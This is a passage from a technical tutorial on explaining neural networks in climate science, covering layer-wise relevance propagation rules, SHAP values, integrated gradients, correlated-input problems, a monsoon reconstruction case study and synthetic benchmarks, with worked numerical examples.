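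Some authors put a plus sign between the two terms and require α + β = 1, as in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023). This is the same rule with the sign of β reversed, so α = 2 and β = 1 becomes α = 2 and β = −1. Copying these values from a study into software that uses the other notation will produce a wrong map.

The gamma rule, from Montavon, Binder and colleagues, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, is a compromise. It amplifies positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ and then proceeds like the z rule, with the contributions

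zⱼₖ = aⱼ · (wⱼₖ + γ · max(wⱼₖ, 0))

For γ = 0 this is the z rule. As γ grows, it approaches the alpha-1-beta-0 rule if the lower units have no negative values. The rules give the following results for the example.

| Rule | Relevance of h₁ and h₂ | Relevance of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| z | 4, −2 | 4, −2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 3.81, −1.90 | 3.59, −1.60 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.5 | 3, −1 | 2, 0 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.67, −0.67 | 1.56, 0.44 |
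| Alpha-1-beta-0 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The alpha-1-beta-0 rule passes all the relevance to h₁ and none to h₂, so the opposing evidence disappears at the first step. The gamma rule keeps some of it, but x₂ changes from opposing the output to supporting it once γ exceeds 0.5. A study that reports using the gamma rule without giving γ therefore omits a value that can determine the sign of a region's relevance.

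Whether losing the negative values is a defect depends on the task. Samek and colleagues regard some negative relevance as spurious, because a zero reference point lies far from the input. Higgs and colleagues accept rules that favour positive contributions when the aim is to find the inputs that drive an extreme event, such as a heatwave. They do not accept them for regression in general, where opposing influences such as forcing and dissipation are part of the physics. In their forecasting network, epsilon-rule maps had a correlation of 0.95 with input times gradient. Switching one layer to the alpha-1-beta-0 rule reduced this to 0.68, or to 0.50 with signs ignored.

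Under the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, all the relevance on a map has the same sign as the output being explained. Mamalakis and colleagues showed this with a class that their network had rejected. That class's score was negative, so every highlighted feature received a negative attribution, even those that had counted in favour of the class. In the dating task, an analyst who asked why the network rejected the 1950s could likewise get an entirely negative map.

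### The baseline inside each rule

The earlier statement that LRP has a baseline of zero holds only for the z rule and, approximately, for the epsilon rule. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) derives LRP rules by looking for a root point at each unit. This is an input at which the unit's relevance is zero, and the method attributes the difference between the actual input and the root point. Each rule corresponds to a different way of finding this point.

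The unit h₂ shows how much root points can differ. Its sum, −x₁ + x₂, is zero wherever the two inputs are equal. For the actual input (1, 2), each input's share is its weight times the difference between its actual value and its value at the root point (actual minus root).

| Rule | Root point of h₂ | Shares of x₁ and x₂ in its value of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| z | (0, 0) | −1, 2 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (0.67, 0.67) | −0.33, 1.33 |
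| Alpha-1-beta-0 | (1, 1) | 0, 1 |
| w² | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5, 0.5 |

The z rule shrinks both inputs to zero. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule shrinks only the input with a positive contribution and leaves the other unchanged. Analysts use the w² rule mainly for the first layer. It takes the nearest root point and divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

The root points also differ between units. For h₁, the alpha-1-beta-0 rule uses (0, 0) instead of (1, 1), so no single baseline map corresponds to the attribution map. In a climate network, this rule compares each first-layer unit with its own altered copy of the year's map, in which the grid points that support the unit have moved towards average and all others have kept their values. Such a map is usually an unrealistic input, since one point can be moved while a neighbour with a similar temperature is not.

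Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined whether this theory justifies the rules. A ReLU network is linear in patches, and the calculation is valid only if the root point lies in the same patch as the input. They tested four rules on a small random network with 1,000 inputs, and every rule produced some root points in other patches. The hand-worked example has the same problem. The formula 4x₁ − x₂ holds near (1, 2) and predicts an output of 4 at (1, 0), but the actual output is 2 because h₂ has switched off. Setting x₂ to zero therefore doesn't change the output, although the z rule gives x₂ an attribution of −2.

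Sixt and Landgraf also proved that if the root points stay constant under small changes to the input, the theory reduces to a form of input times gradient. If the root points can vary with the input, a suitable choice of them can justify any explanation. This result holds for ReLU networks generally, whereas the random network only proves that failures exist. Deep Taylor decomposition explains what a rule compares, but it gives no reason to prefer one rule to another.

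### Convolution and pooling

The same rules apply to a convolution, with the sums running over the block of grid points that a filter covers. A grid point receives relevance from every filter position that covers it. The CNN of Bommer and colleagues uses 6 by 6 filters that move two points at a time, so nine positions of each filter cover each interior point.

Pooling layers have no trained weights, but average pooling is a sum with equal weights, so the z rule applies directly. For max pooling, LRP can either pass all the relevance to the largest value in the block, as the gradient does, or divide it among all the values. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, divided it in proportion to the squared values.

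A row of three grid points with the values (1, 3, 2) is enough to compare the options. A filter that adds neighbouring points produces 1 + 3 = 4 and 3 + 2 = 5, which a pooling layer combines into one output.

| Pooling and rule | Output | Relevance of the three points |
|---|---|---|
| Max, all to the largest | 5 | 0, 3, 2 |
| Max, by squared values | 5 | 0.49, 3.29, 1.22 |
| Average, z rule | 4.5 | 0.5, 3, 1 |

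The first option shows the points that produced the output. The second produces a smoother map because it also assigns relevance to the first point, even though a small change there would have no effect. A scientist looking for the exact position of a front would prefer the first option.

Many CNNs also contain batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts the values of each filter by numbers that stay fixed after training. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* follows an earlier recommendation to merge this step with the neighbouring convolution or dense layer into one linear layer before applying LRP. Otherwise the shifts act as additional biases.

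### Composite schemes

Most analysts of CNNs combine several rules. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual composite scheme, which uses the z or epsilon rule in the dense layers, which combine evidence for and against each class, and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, where the gradient becomes noisy. Neither the z rule nor the alpha-1-beta-0 rule works well when applied to every layer of a deep network. The z rule separates classes poorly because of gradient shattering, and the alpha-1-beta-0 rule marks the same objects whichever class it is used to explain.

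| Layer | Typical rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Output and dense layers | z, or epsilon with a small ε | Keep the opposing evidence, so that maps differ between classes |
| Convolutions | Alpha-beta, or gamma with γ falling towards the output | Suppress noise |
| Batch normalisation | None, after merging | Avoid additional biases |
| Max pooling | All to the largest value, or shares by squared value | Follow the gradient, or obtain a smoother map |
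| Average pooling | z | Treat it as an ordinary weighted sum |
| First convolution | Flat, w² or box | Give credit to inputs of zero |

Binder and colleagues used the gamma version on VGG-16, a CNN for photographs, reducing γ from 1 in the lowest convolutions to 0.01 in the highest. To test their own scheme, Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box around the object in about 10,000 photographs, correcting for the size of the box so that a uniform map scores 1. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule scored 1.5, the z rule 2.1 and the composite schemes 2.5 to 2.7. The test assumes that the network relies on the object. Occlusion experiments supported this assumption for photographs, but a map of global temperatures has no such object.

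A composite map also can't show which grid points within a pattern weakened it, though it can show that the whole pattern counted against a decade. This is because, with the alpha-1-beta-0 rule in the convolutions, each feature at the top of the convolutional layers gets its sign from the dense layers and passes that sign on to everything that activated it.

The rule for the first layer matters because most rules give no relevance to inputs that are exactly zero. Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from all the inputs of a trained CNN and adjusted the biases so that its predictions stayed identical. The z, alpha-1-beta-0 and plain composite rules highlighted whole shapes in the original images, but only the outlines after the shift, when the shapes had values of zero. The composite map with a flat rule in the first layer did not change.

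The flat rule divides a unit's relevance equally among all the inputs connected to it, whatever their values or weights, so even an input the network doesn't use can receive relevance. For a CNN with several variables as channels, the rule gives all variables the same relevance at each grid point, so the map shows where the evidence was but not whether it came from the wind or the water vapour. The rule is useless in a dense network, where every unit connects to every grid point and the map is therefore uniform. The box rule is for inputs with fixed limits, such as pixel brightness, and standardised anomalies have no such limits.

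### The objection that some rules barely depend on the upper layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf raised a more serious problem with rules that pass on only positive contributions. Changing the output weight of h₂ from −2 to −3 in the example lowers the output to 1. The z rule then gives (5, −4). The alpha-1-beta-0 rule gives (0.5, 0.5), which is the same map as before the weight change once both maps are rescaled to a common maximum, as analysts often do.

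In deeper networks the effect comes from repeated mixing. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, the split is 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. Starting at the second unit reverses these splits, so after three layers the starting point hardly matters. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, long chains of non-negative shares always converge to a pattern that doesn't depend on the starting point. The upper layers can then change the overall size of the relevance but not its pattern.

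Negative shares preserve the difference between the two starting points. If each unit instead passes on 200% and −100% of its relevance, the starting points lead to (5, −4) and (−4, 5) after two layers. But the values grow far beyond their total of 1, which is how noise builds up in z-rule maps.

Sixt and colleagues tested the theory on VGG-16, the deeper ResNet-50 and a six-layer network. They replaced the relevance in an upper layer with random numbers, propagated it downwards and compared the results across draws. For most of the modified rules, the similarity was at least 0.99, where 1 means the same pattern. The z rule and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a chosen reference input, were exceptions. With the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, the median similarity in the six-layer network exceeded 0.999999. The setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged. Higher values of α reduced this convergence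 in VGG-16 but made the maps noisy.

Composite schemes solve part of the problem. In VGG-16, the z rule in the dense layers determined which regions of the map received more or less relevance, but the fine structure within each region stayed the same. In ResNet-50, the composite scheme did not prevent the convergence. A layer that averages over the whole map sends the same values back to every position, and the last convolutions work on maps of only 7 by 7 points, where a few successive 3 by 3 filters connect nearly all positions.

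Binder and colleagues, who include several developers of LRP, replied mainly to the test that had revealed the problem, in which researchers randomise a network's weights from the top down and expect the attribution maps to change. They proved that noisy maps do better on the usual similarity score, because unrelated random maps look maximally different from each other. They also argued that the maps should stay somewhat similar, because a feature that the lower layers don't respond to remains irrelevant whatever happens above them, and strongly active channels tend to stay influential after randomisation. In tests that blurred parts of an image and recorded the change in the prediction, several LRP variants did better than gradient methods.

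These arguments weaken the case for ranking methods by randomisation scores, but they do not refute the proof about non-negative shares. Kohlbrenner and colleagues had themselves reported that uniform alpha-beta maps barely distinguish between classes. When Sixt and Landgraf later examined a claim by Arras and colleagues that LRP did not have this problem on artificial images of simple objects, they found that the alpha-1-beta-0 maps looked the same for the correct answer, a wrong answer and a different question.

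*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes instead that such maps show the input information the network uses and do not score the inputs. If this is right, an alpha-1-beta-0 map may still show where useful evidence is, but its values are not shares of the prediction.

Climate networks are often shallow, but this only partly prevents the relevance maps for different outputs from converging to the same pattern. Convergence is faster in dense layers than in convolutions, because each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. An analyst who uses the alpha-1-beta-0 rule throughout a dense network can check for convergence by also propagating the score of a very different decade. If the two maps match after rescaling, they don't explain why the network preferred one decade to the other.

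### Attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many weather models, contain attention layers, which the rules above don't cover. An attention layer computes a weighted average of values from different positions. Its output is a product of the weights and the values, which both depend on the input.

The simplest extension of LRP treats the attention weights as constants for a given map. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the values are 5 and 10, the output is 4 + 2 = 6, and the z rule passes on relevance in the ratio 4 to 2. This ignores how the network computed the weights. A later extension gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the attention weights, and propagates the second half back through the softmax that produced the weights. Both extensions also need a special rule for layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends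 on the input. The usual rule treats this divisor as a constant too.

### Software

Kohlbrenner and colleagues used iNNvestigate for models in Keras and the LRP Toolbox for a model in Caffe, a framework last released in 2017. For PyTorch, Captum offers LRP alongside other attribution methods, while Zennit specialises in LRP and provides ready-made composite schemes and tools for merging batch normalisation. The R package innsight offers the z, epsilon and alpha-beta rules and lets users choose a rule for each layer.

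Before starting a project, a user should check when a package was last released and which versions of Keras or PyTorch it supports. A package without recent updates may fail on newer layer types or need an old version of the framework used to train the network.

The small network from this section is a convenient test for any installation. The z rule should return (4, −2) and the alpha-1-beta-0 rule (1, 1). Adding the bias of −1 to h₁ then tests whether the software includes biases in the denominator. The z rule should return (4, −2) again if it does and (3.5, −2.5) if it doesn't.

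## Computing SHAP values and integrated gradients

Setting x₂ to zero in the small ReLU network of the last section leaves the output at 2, although the z rule gives x₂ an attribution of −2. SHAP values are based on experiments like this one, in which the analyst replaces some inputs with their baseline values and records how much the output changes. The effect of one input usually depends on which others still have their actual values, so its SHAP value averages that effect over all subsets of the other inputs.

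### Adding the inputs in every order

Take a function that predicts rainfall from the strength w of an onshore wind and the humidity h of the air:

f = 2w + wh

For w = 1 and h = 3, the model predicts 5. At the baseline (0, 0), which represents calm, dry air, it predicts 0. To divide the 5 between the two inputs, we start at the baseline and switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, which can be done in two orders.

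| Order | Change from adding w | Change from adding h | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| w first, then h | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| h first, then w | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

Humidity adds nothing when it comes first, because the function gives no rain for moist air without wind. Each order starts at the baseline prediction and ends at the actual one, so its changes add up to the difference between the two. SHAP values are the averages of these changes over all orders, so they always add up to the same difference.

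With n inputs there are n! orders. The change from adding input i depends only on which inputs came before it, and not on their sequence. If S is the set of earlier inputs and |S| is their number, there are |S|! ways to arrange them and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the inputs that follow i. Write v(S) for the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest are missing. The SHAP value of input i is then

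φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. For three inputs, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set with one of the other inputs, and 1/3 for the set with both.

Lloyd Shapley derived this formula in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned it into a general method for explaining models. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, which Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) list in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. The shares add up to the total. Two inputs with the same effect in every set get the same share, and an input that never changes v gets zero. The shares for a sum of two functions are the sums of the shares for each function. This uniqueness is often cited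 as the main argument for SHAP values. It holds only once v is given, so the analyst still has to decide what the network should receive in place of the missing inputs, and most of the difficulties with climate data come from that decision.

In this example, the input times gradient attributions do not sum to the output. The gradient at (1, 3) is (2 + h, w) = (5, 1), so the attributions are 5 and 3, which sum to 8. The term wh contributes 3 to the output, and input times gradient assigns the full 3 to each input. SHAP values split it equally between them.

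The baseline (0, 1), calm air with some moisture, also gives a prediction of 0. Adding the wind first now raises the output by 3, and adding it second still raises it by 5, so the SHAP values are 4 for wind and 1 for humidity. When the baseline is a set of inputs, v(S) is the average output over the set, and each SHAP value is the average of the values computed with each input as the only baseline. For the set containing (0, 0) and (0, 1), the SHAP values are 3.75 for wind and 1.25 for humidity.

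### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients move all the inputs from the baseline b to their actual values x at the same time, along a straight line:

attribution of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + r(x − b)) dr

The number r is the fraction of the path already covered. In the rainfall example with the baseline (0, 0), the wind is r and the humidity is 3r, so the gradient is (2 + 3r, r). Its average along the path is (3.5, 0.5). Multiplying by the total changes of 1 and 3 gives 3.5 and 1.5, the same as the SHAP values. The baseline (0, 1) gives 4 and 1, which also match the SHAP values for that baseline.

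Higgs and colleagues note that the two methods are guaranteed to agree only for additive models, in which each term depends on a single input. They also agree on products such as wh, in which every input appears only to the first power, because both divide the product equally among its factors. They can differ when a function contains higher powers, thresholds or maxima, and neural networks contain many thresholds. The following examples all use a baseline of zero.

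| Function | Input | SHAP values | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2w + wh | (1, 3) | 3.5, 1.5 | 3.5, 1.5 |
| x₁²x₂ | (1, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Small ReLU network from the LRP section | (1, 2) | 3, −1 | 4, −2 |
| Largest of three inputs | (5, 4, 0) | 3, 2, 0 | 5, 0, 0 |

In the ReLU network, integrated gradients give the same result as the z rule. The network has no biases, so shrinking the whole input towards zero leaves the same units active, and the gradient is constant along the path. SHAP values also use the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 2), where one of the hidden units behaves differently. Adding x₂ first lowers the output by 2 and adding it second changes nothing, so its SHAP value is the average, −1.

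The last row comes from a test by Lundberg and Lee. Three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and together they earn 5 dollars, one for each of the best man's correct answers. Along the straight path, the first man is always ahead, so integrated gradients give him all the credit. SHAP values also give credit to the second man, who would have earned 4 dollars without the first. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide the money, and the most common answer was much closer to the SHAP values than to the results of the competing methods they tested. A max-pooling layer in a CNN also takes the maximum of its inputs. A scientist might want integrated gradients, which show which grid point set the value of a block, or SHAP values, which also credit a neighbour that would have replaced it.

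A computer approximates the integral by a sum. With 50 steps, one attribution map takes 50 backward passes, however many grid points it has. If the attributions do not add up to the difference between the two predictions, the analyst should use more steps.

The points along the path are blends of two maps, which may be unrealistic inputs. For example, the blend halfway between a map with a weather front over Ireland and one with the front over Germany has two fronts of half the strength. Higgs and colleagues warn that such inputs can bring spurious sensitivities into the average, even when both end points are physically sound.

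### The number of subsets

Exact SHAP values require the network's output for every subset of the inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. Clare and colleagues could calculate exact values because their eight ocean variables have only 256 subsets. Twenty inputs have about a million. The yearly temperature maps of Bommer and colleagues have 13,680 grid points, so the number of subsets has more than 4,000 digits. Using a baseline set multiplies the number of network runs. With 100 baseline maps, eight inputs require up to 25,600 runs.

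Two ways around this problem are to approximate the SHAP values and to reduce the number of inputs by combining grid points into regions.

### KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the calculation into a linear regression:

1. Draw a random sample of subsets.
2. For each subset S, keep the actual values of the inputs in S, fill in the others from maps in the baseline set, and average the network's outputs. This gives an estimate of v(S).
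3. Fit a linear model that predicts v(S) as a constant plus one coefficient for each input in S. The coefficients are the SHAP values.

The regression must match the outputs for the empty set and the full set exactly, which makes the values add up. For any other subset with s of the n inputs, the weight in the regression is

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With eight inputs, a subset of one or seven inputs has 20 times the weight of a subset of four. These small and large subsets are the most informative about single inputs.

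The rainfall example shows why a regression can recover an average over orders. The two remaining subsets are {w}, with an output of 2, and {h}, with an output of 0. The coefficients should be as close as possible to 2 and 0, but they must add up to 5. The closest fit raises both by 1.5, to 3.5 for w and 1.5 for h.

KernelSHAP only needs a model's outputs, so it works for any type of model, but it has to run the model many times. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain the classification of one image of a handwritten digit, which has 784 pixels. A map with 13,680 grid points has 17 times as many unknown coefficients, and the regression needs at least one subset for each of them. With fewer subsets, the analyst has to add a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, and the resulting map of SHAP values partly reflects the penalty. KernelSHAP also assumes that the inputs are statistically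 independent, because step 2 fills in the missing values without regard to the ones it keeps.

DeepSHAP instead passes attributions backwards through the layers, as LRP does, and compares each unit's value with its baseline value. It replaces the slope of each activation function g, which backpropagation would use, with the ratio of the change in output to the change in input, (g(z) − g(z_b)) / (z − z_b), where z is the unit's input and z_b is its input at the baseline. This takes about one backward pass per baseline map, so DeepSHAP can handle large grids.

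DeepSHAP assumes that the inputs are independent and treats the network as approximately linear when it chains the layers together. For the small ReLU network, it gives (4, −2), while the exact SHAP values are (3, −1). Each step is correct for its own unit, but the chain doesn't account for how removing x₁ or x₂ changes the hidden units' response to the other input. The error can therefore be large when inputs interact strongly. DeepSHAP also requires a rule for every type of layer in the network.

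Integrated gradients also give (4, −2), so the near-identical maps Mamalakis and colleagues obtained with the two methods are not evidence that either is close to the exact SHAP values. The error was probably small, however, because their task was nearly linear.

GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over a baseline set. Hui and colleagues, who used it for networks that forecast El Niño, give the formula for n baseline maps z₁ to z_n:

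attribution of input j = (1/n) Σᵢ (xⱼ − zᵢⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (rx + (1 − r)zᵢ) dr

Software usually estimates this average by repeatedly drawing a baseline map and a point on the path at random and computing the gradient there. The result is noisy if there are few draws. The method requires a differentiable model, and it differs from exact SHAP values wherever integrated gradients do. For the rainfall example and the two baselines above, it gives the exact SHAP values of 3.75 and 1.25, but for the small ReLU network with a zero baseline it gives (4, −2).

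### Why correlated inputs mislead

As a simplified case of neighbouring grid points that vary together, suppose that two points always have the same anomaly, and consider two networks:

- Network A computes x₁.
- Network B computes 10x₁ − 9x₂.

Networks A and B give the same output for every map that can occur. In a year with anomalies of (2, 2), both predict 2, but with a zero baseline the SHAP values are (2, 0) for network A and (20, −18) for network B. To obtain the 20, the calculation runs network B on a map where the first point is two standard deviations warmer than usual and the second is average. No such year exists, so the training data did not constrain the network's output for that map. The penalty on large weights that Barnes and colleagues used makes a network like B less likely, since it favours (x₁ + x₂)/2, with SHAP values of (1, 1), but the calculation still uses unrealistic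 maps.

Variables at the same place are also linked. Warm air can hold more water vapour, and away from the equator large-scale winds closely follow the pressure pattern. Replacing the pressure map with its baseline while keeping the winds creates an atmosphere in which the two no longer match.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, tested how often unrealistic inputs lead to wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 artificial data points with 20 inputs each. In 99% of them, all 20 inputs were noisy readings of the same hidden value, which was either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five inputs were readings of the opposite value. A model detected these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest SHAP values to the first five inputs. When the calculation filled in missing inputs independently,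 the explanation was wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. This happened because mixing values from different data points created new outliers, which the model also flagged.

A temperature map has thousands of such dependent readings, but the test doesn't show that two thirds of climate attribution maps are wrong, because its task consisted entirely of detecting broken correlations, where unrealistic inputs do the most harm. Higgs and colleagues conclude that the use of unrealistic inputs is well established, but that its effect on explanations of realistic Earth system models has not been measured. They cite a synthetic experiment by Krell and colleagues as an early sign that the effect is significant.

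### Marginal and conditional SHAP

The problem lies in how the calculation fills in the missing inputs. Marginal SHAP draws them from the baseline set regardless of the known inputs. Conditional SHAP draws them from the values that are likely given the known inputs:

- marginal: v(S) = average of f(x_S, x′), with x′ drawn from all the data
- conditional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, x′), with x′ drawn from data in which the inputs in S have the values x_S

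For example, suppose two standardised grid points have a correlation of 0.9 and follow a normal distribution. The first has an anomaly of 2 and the second is missing. Marginal SHAP fills in values around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Conditional SHAP fills in values around 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the pair resembles one from a real map.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using the conditional average, then assumed independent inputs to make the calculation feasible. Most software makes the same assumption, so published SHAP values are usually based on the marginal average.

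For the twin grid points with identical anomalies, conditional SHAP gives (1, 1) for both network A and network B. Knowing either point reveals the other, so whichever comes first raises the expected output from 0 to 2, and the second adds nothing. Frye and colleagues show that conditional SHAP gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on realistic inputs. As an example, they retrained a network that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, adding a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The other inputs still let the network make the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. The marginal SHAP value for sex fell to zero, but the conditional values were similar before and after retraining.

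Conditional SHAP has the drawback of giving x₂ half of the credit in network A, which ignores x₂. Conditional values show how much information an input carries about the output. Frye and colleagues confirmed this with survey data on drug use. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of ten inputs and measured how much each input improved accuracy. The results matched the conditional SHAP values of a single model trained on all ten inputs.

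The choice between conditional and marginal SHAP values therefore depends on the question. For a network that estimates the date of a temperature map, a conditional SHAP map may highlight the Himalayas only because they warm together with a region the network does use, so it can mislead a scientist who wants to know whether the network relies on the Himalayas. A marginal SHAP map can mislead a scientist who wants to know where temperature maps contain information about the date, because the network may have picked one of several equally informative regions.

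Aas and colleagues developed ways to estimate the conditional averages. One assumes that the inputs follow a joint normal distribution, and another gives more weight to training examples that resemble the known inputs. In tests with ten skewed, correlated inputs, the mean error was 1.18 for the original KernelSHAP and 0.20 for a combination of these two approaches. In a test with three normally distributed inputs, the original method was worse than all the alternatives at correlations above 0.05. They measured the errors against exact conditional SHAP values, so the tests show that marginal values approximate conditional ones poorly, but not that conditional values are the right explanation.

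The conditional method and the original KernelSHAP can give opposite results for the same prediction. In a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 inputs, one group of inputs raised a particular customer's predicted risk more than any other group according to the conditional method, but lowered it the most according to the original KernelSHAP.

Estimating conditional averages is difficult for maps. The approach based on the normal distribution requires the covariances between all inputs, which for 13,680 grid points means about 94 million distinct numbers. The formula also requires inverting covariance matrices for sets of grid points, which is impossible for larger sets when the covariances are estimated from as few maps as the 6,440 that Bommer and colleagues had. The approach based on similar examples works well only for a small number of known inputs, and Aas and colleagues used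 it for up to three. Frye and colleagues instead train a second model, which either generates plausible values for the missing inputs or predicts v(S) directly. This scales to larger data, but the explanation then also depends on the second model's accuracy.

### Grouping and pruning

Treating a whole region as one input avoids many unrealistic inputs without an additional model. *groupShapley* (2021) computes Shapley values for groups of inputs. In the twin example, the group containing both points gets an attribution of 2 in both network A and network B. Ten regions have only 1,024 subsets, so the values can be calculated exactly for a large map.

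Grouping inputs into regions loses spatial detail, so the map can't show which part of a region mattered. It also doesn't remove the links between regions. El Niño changes temperatures in many parts of the world at once, so a calculation that replaces the tropical Pacific while keeping North America still mixes two climate states. A replaced region may also have an abrupt edge. A CNN's filters respond to local contrasts, so they may react to this edge as if it were a front.

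Aas and colleagues group the inputs only after calculating the SHAP values. They measure how strongly each pair of inputs rises and falls together, cluster the closely related ones, and show the sum of the SHAP values in each cluster. In the mortgage example, this reduced 28 inputs to 12 groups. Grouping makes the result easier to read, but a marginal calculation still uses unrealistic combinations of inputs.

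Pruning drops correlated inputs before training, as Hunt and Turner did for monsoon low-pressure systems with a limit of 0.5. This has three disadvantages for attribution:

- The credit of a dropped input goes to the inputs that remain. If a study drops humidity because it correlates with temperature, a large SHAP value for temperature may be partly an effect of humidity.
- The check of pairs can miss dependence on several inputs together. An input that is the sum of ten independent inputs with equal variance has a correlation of only 0.32 with each of them.
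- On a fine grid, a limit of 0.5 would remove most points around every point that stays.

The approaches compare as follows for the twin grid points with anomalies of (2, 2).

| Approach | Network A: x₁ | Network B: 10x₁ − 9x₂ | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 2, 0 | 20, −18 | Unrealistic inputs |
| Conditional SHAP | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | An estimate of how the inputs depend on each other; credit for unused inputs |
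| Grouping | 2 for the pair | 2 for the pair | Loss of spatial detail |
| Pruning x₂ and retraining | 2 for x₁ | 2 for x₁ | A new network; credit for x₁ may belong to x₂ |

### KernelSHAP for five centuries of monsoon rainfall

*A novel explainable deep learning framework for reconstructing South Asian palaeomonsoons* (Hunt and Harrison, 2025) applies KernelSHAP to networks that reconstruct Indian summer monsoon rainfall since 1500. For each year, the inputs are values from 155 natural records of past climate, including tree rings and cave deposits, and the output is a map of rainfall anomalies on a 129 by 135 grid. Dense layers process the inputs, and convolutions then expand the result into the map.

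Hunt and Harrison trained the CNNs on only 94 years of rain gauge maps, from 1901 to 1994. To limit overfitting, they trained many CNNs, each without a few years, kept those that did well on a withheld year, and averaged their predictions. For years the CNNs had not seen, the median correlation between the predicted and observed rainfall patterns was about 0.4, compared with about 0.1 for two regression methods. ERA5, a widely used dataset that combines weather observations with a forecast model, reached about 0.3 against the gauge maps for 1940 to 2022.

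KernelSHAP was feasible because each run of the network on a subset of the records predicts rainfall at all 17,415 grid points, so the same runs serve every point. Even so, 155 records have about 5 × 10⁴⁶ subsets, and the regression can use only a sample of them. Hunt and Harrison averaged the absolute SHAP values of each record over the predictions, which gave one map per record. A value of 0.1 on a map means that the record changes the predicted rainfall at that point by 0.1 standard deviations on average.

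They show the maps for four records:

- A tree-ring record from central Nepal affects the nearby Himalayan foothills and also much of central India.
- A tree-ring record from Kerala, in the far south, has a strong local effect and also influences predictions for much of northern India.
- A tree-ring record from Ladakh affects only its immediate surroundings, and less than other records nearby.
- A cave deposit from the island of Socotra, in the western Indian Ocean, strongly affects predictions for central and western India.

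Hunt and Harrison attribute the long-distance effects to the monsoon circulation. The Somali jet, a strong low-level wind, passes over Socotra and carries moisture to India, and a stronger monsoon brings more rain to both Kerala and the north. This explanation is plausible, but the same circulation makes the records correlated. KernelSHAP combines the Kerala value of a wet year with the Nepal value of a dry year, a mixture that may not occur in the training data.

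The small effect of the Ladakh record is just as hard to interpret. Hunt and Harrison found that records with a purely local effect are most common where there are many records, and that each makes only a small adjustment. When several records carry the same signal, a network can spread its weight over them or rely on one. Either way, the value for a single record is a poor measure of how well tree growth there reflects rainfall. Treating the records of each region as one group before the calculation would show their joint influence. This influence can't be found by adding up the published maps, because they show absolute values, which don't cancel when one record raises the prediction and another lowers it.

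## Testing the methods where the right answer is known

Nobody knows how much the Ladakh tree rings should have contributed to the reconstructed monsoon, so Hunt and Harrison couldn't check whether KernelSHAP gave the rings the right share. The same problem affects almost every attribution map in climate science. Researchers can avoid it with a synthetic benchmark, a dataset of inputs and outputs they generate using a function whose contributions they can calculate. They train a network on the dataset until it nearly reproduces the function, then compare each method's map with the calculated contributions.

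Labelled real data are a poor substitute for data where the right explanation is known. In an example from *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), some bird species appear in photographs only against certain backgrounds, such as trees. A network may recognise the species by the trees, so the outline of the bird isn't necessarily the right explanation. The paper's benchmark places circles, squares and triangles over busy scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, where it is more reasonable to assume that the network relies on the shapes.

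### The network may have learned another function

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes between two meanings of the right answer, the inputs' contributions in the process that generated the data and their contributions in the trained network. Attribution methods explain the network, but a benchmark built from a known function gives the contributions in that function. These contributions match those in the network only if the network has learned the function.

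The twin grid points from the SHAP section always have the same anomaly, so if the benchmark function is f = x₁, a network that has learned (x₁ + x₂)/2 predicts every output perfectly. For the input (2, 2), a method that returns (1, 1) explains this network correctly, but the benchmark's answer is (2, 0), so the explanation counts as an error.

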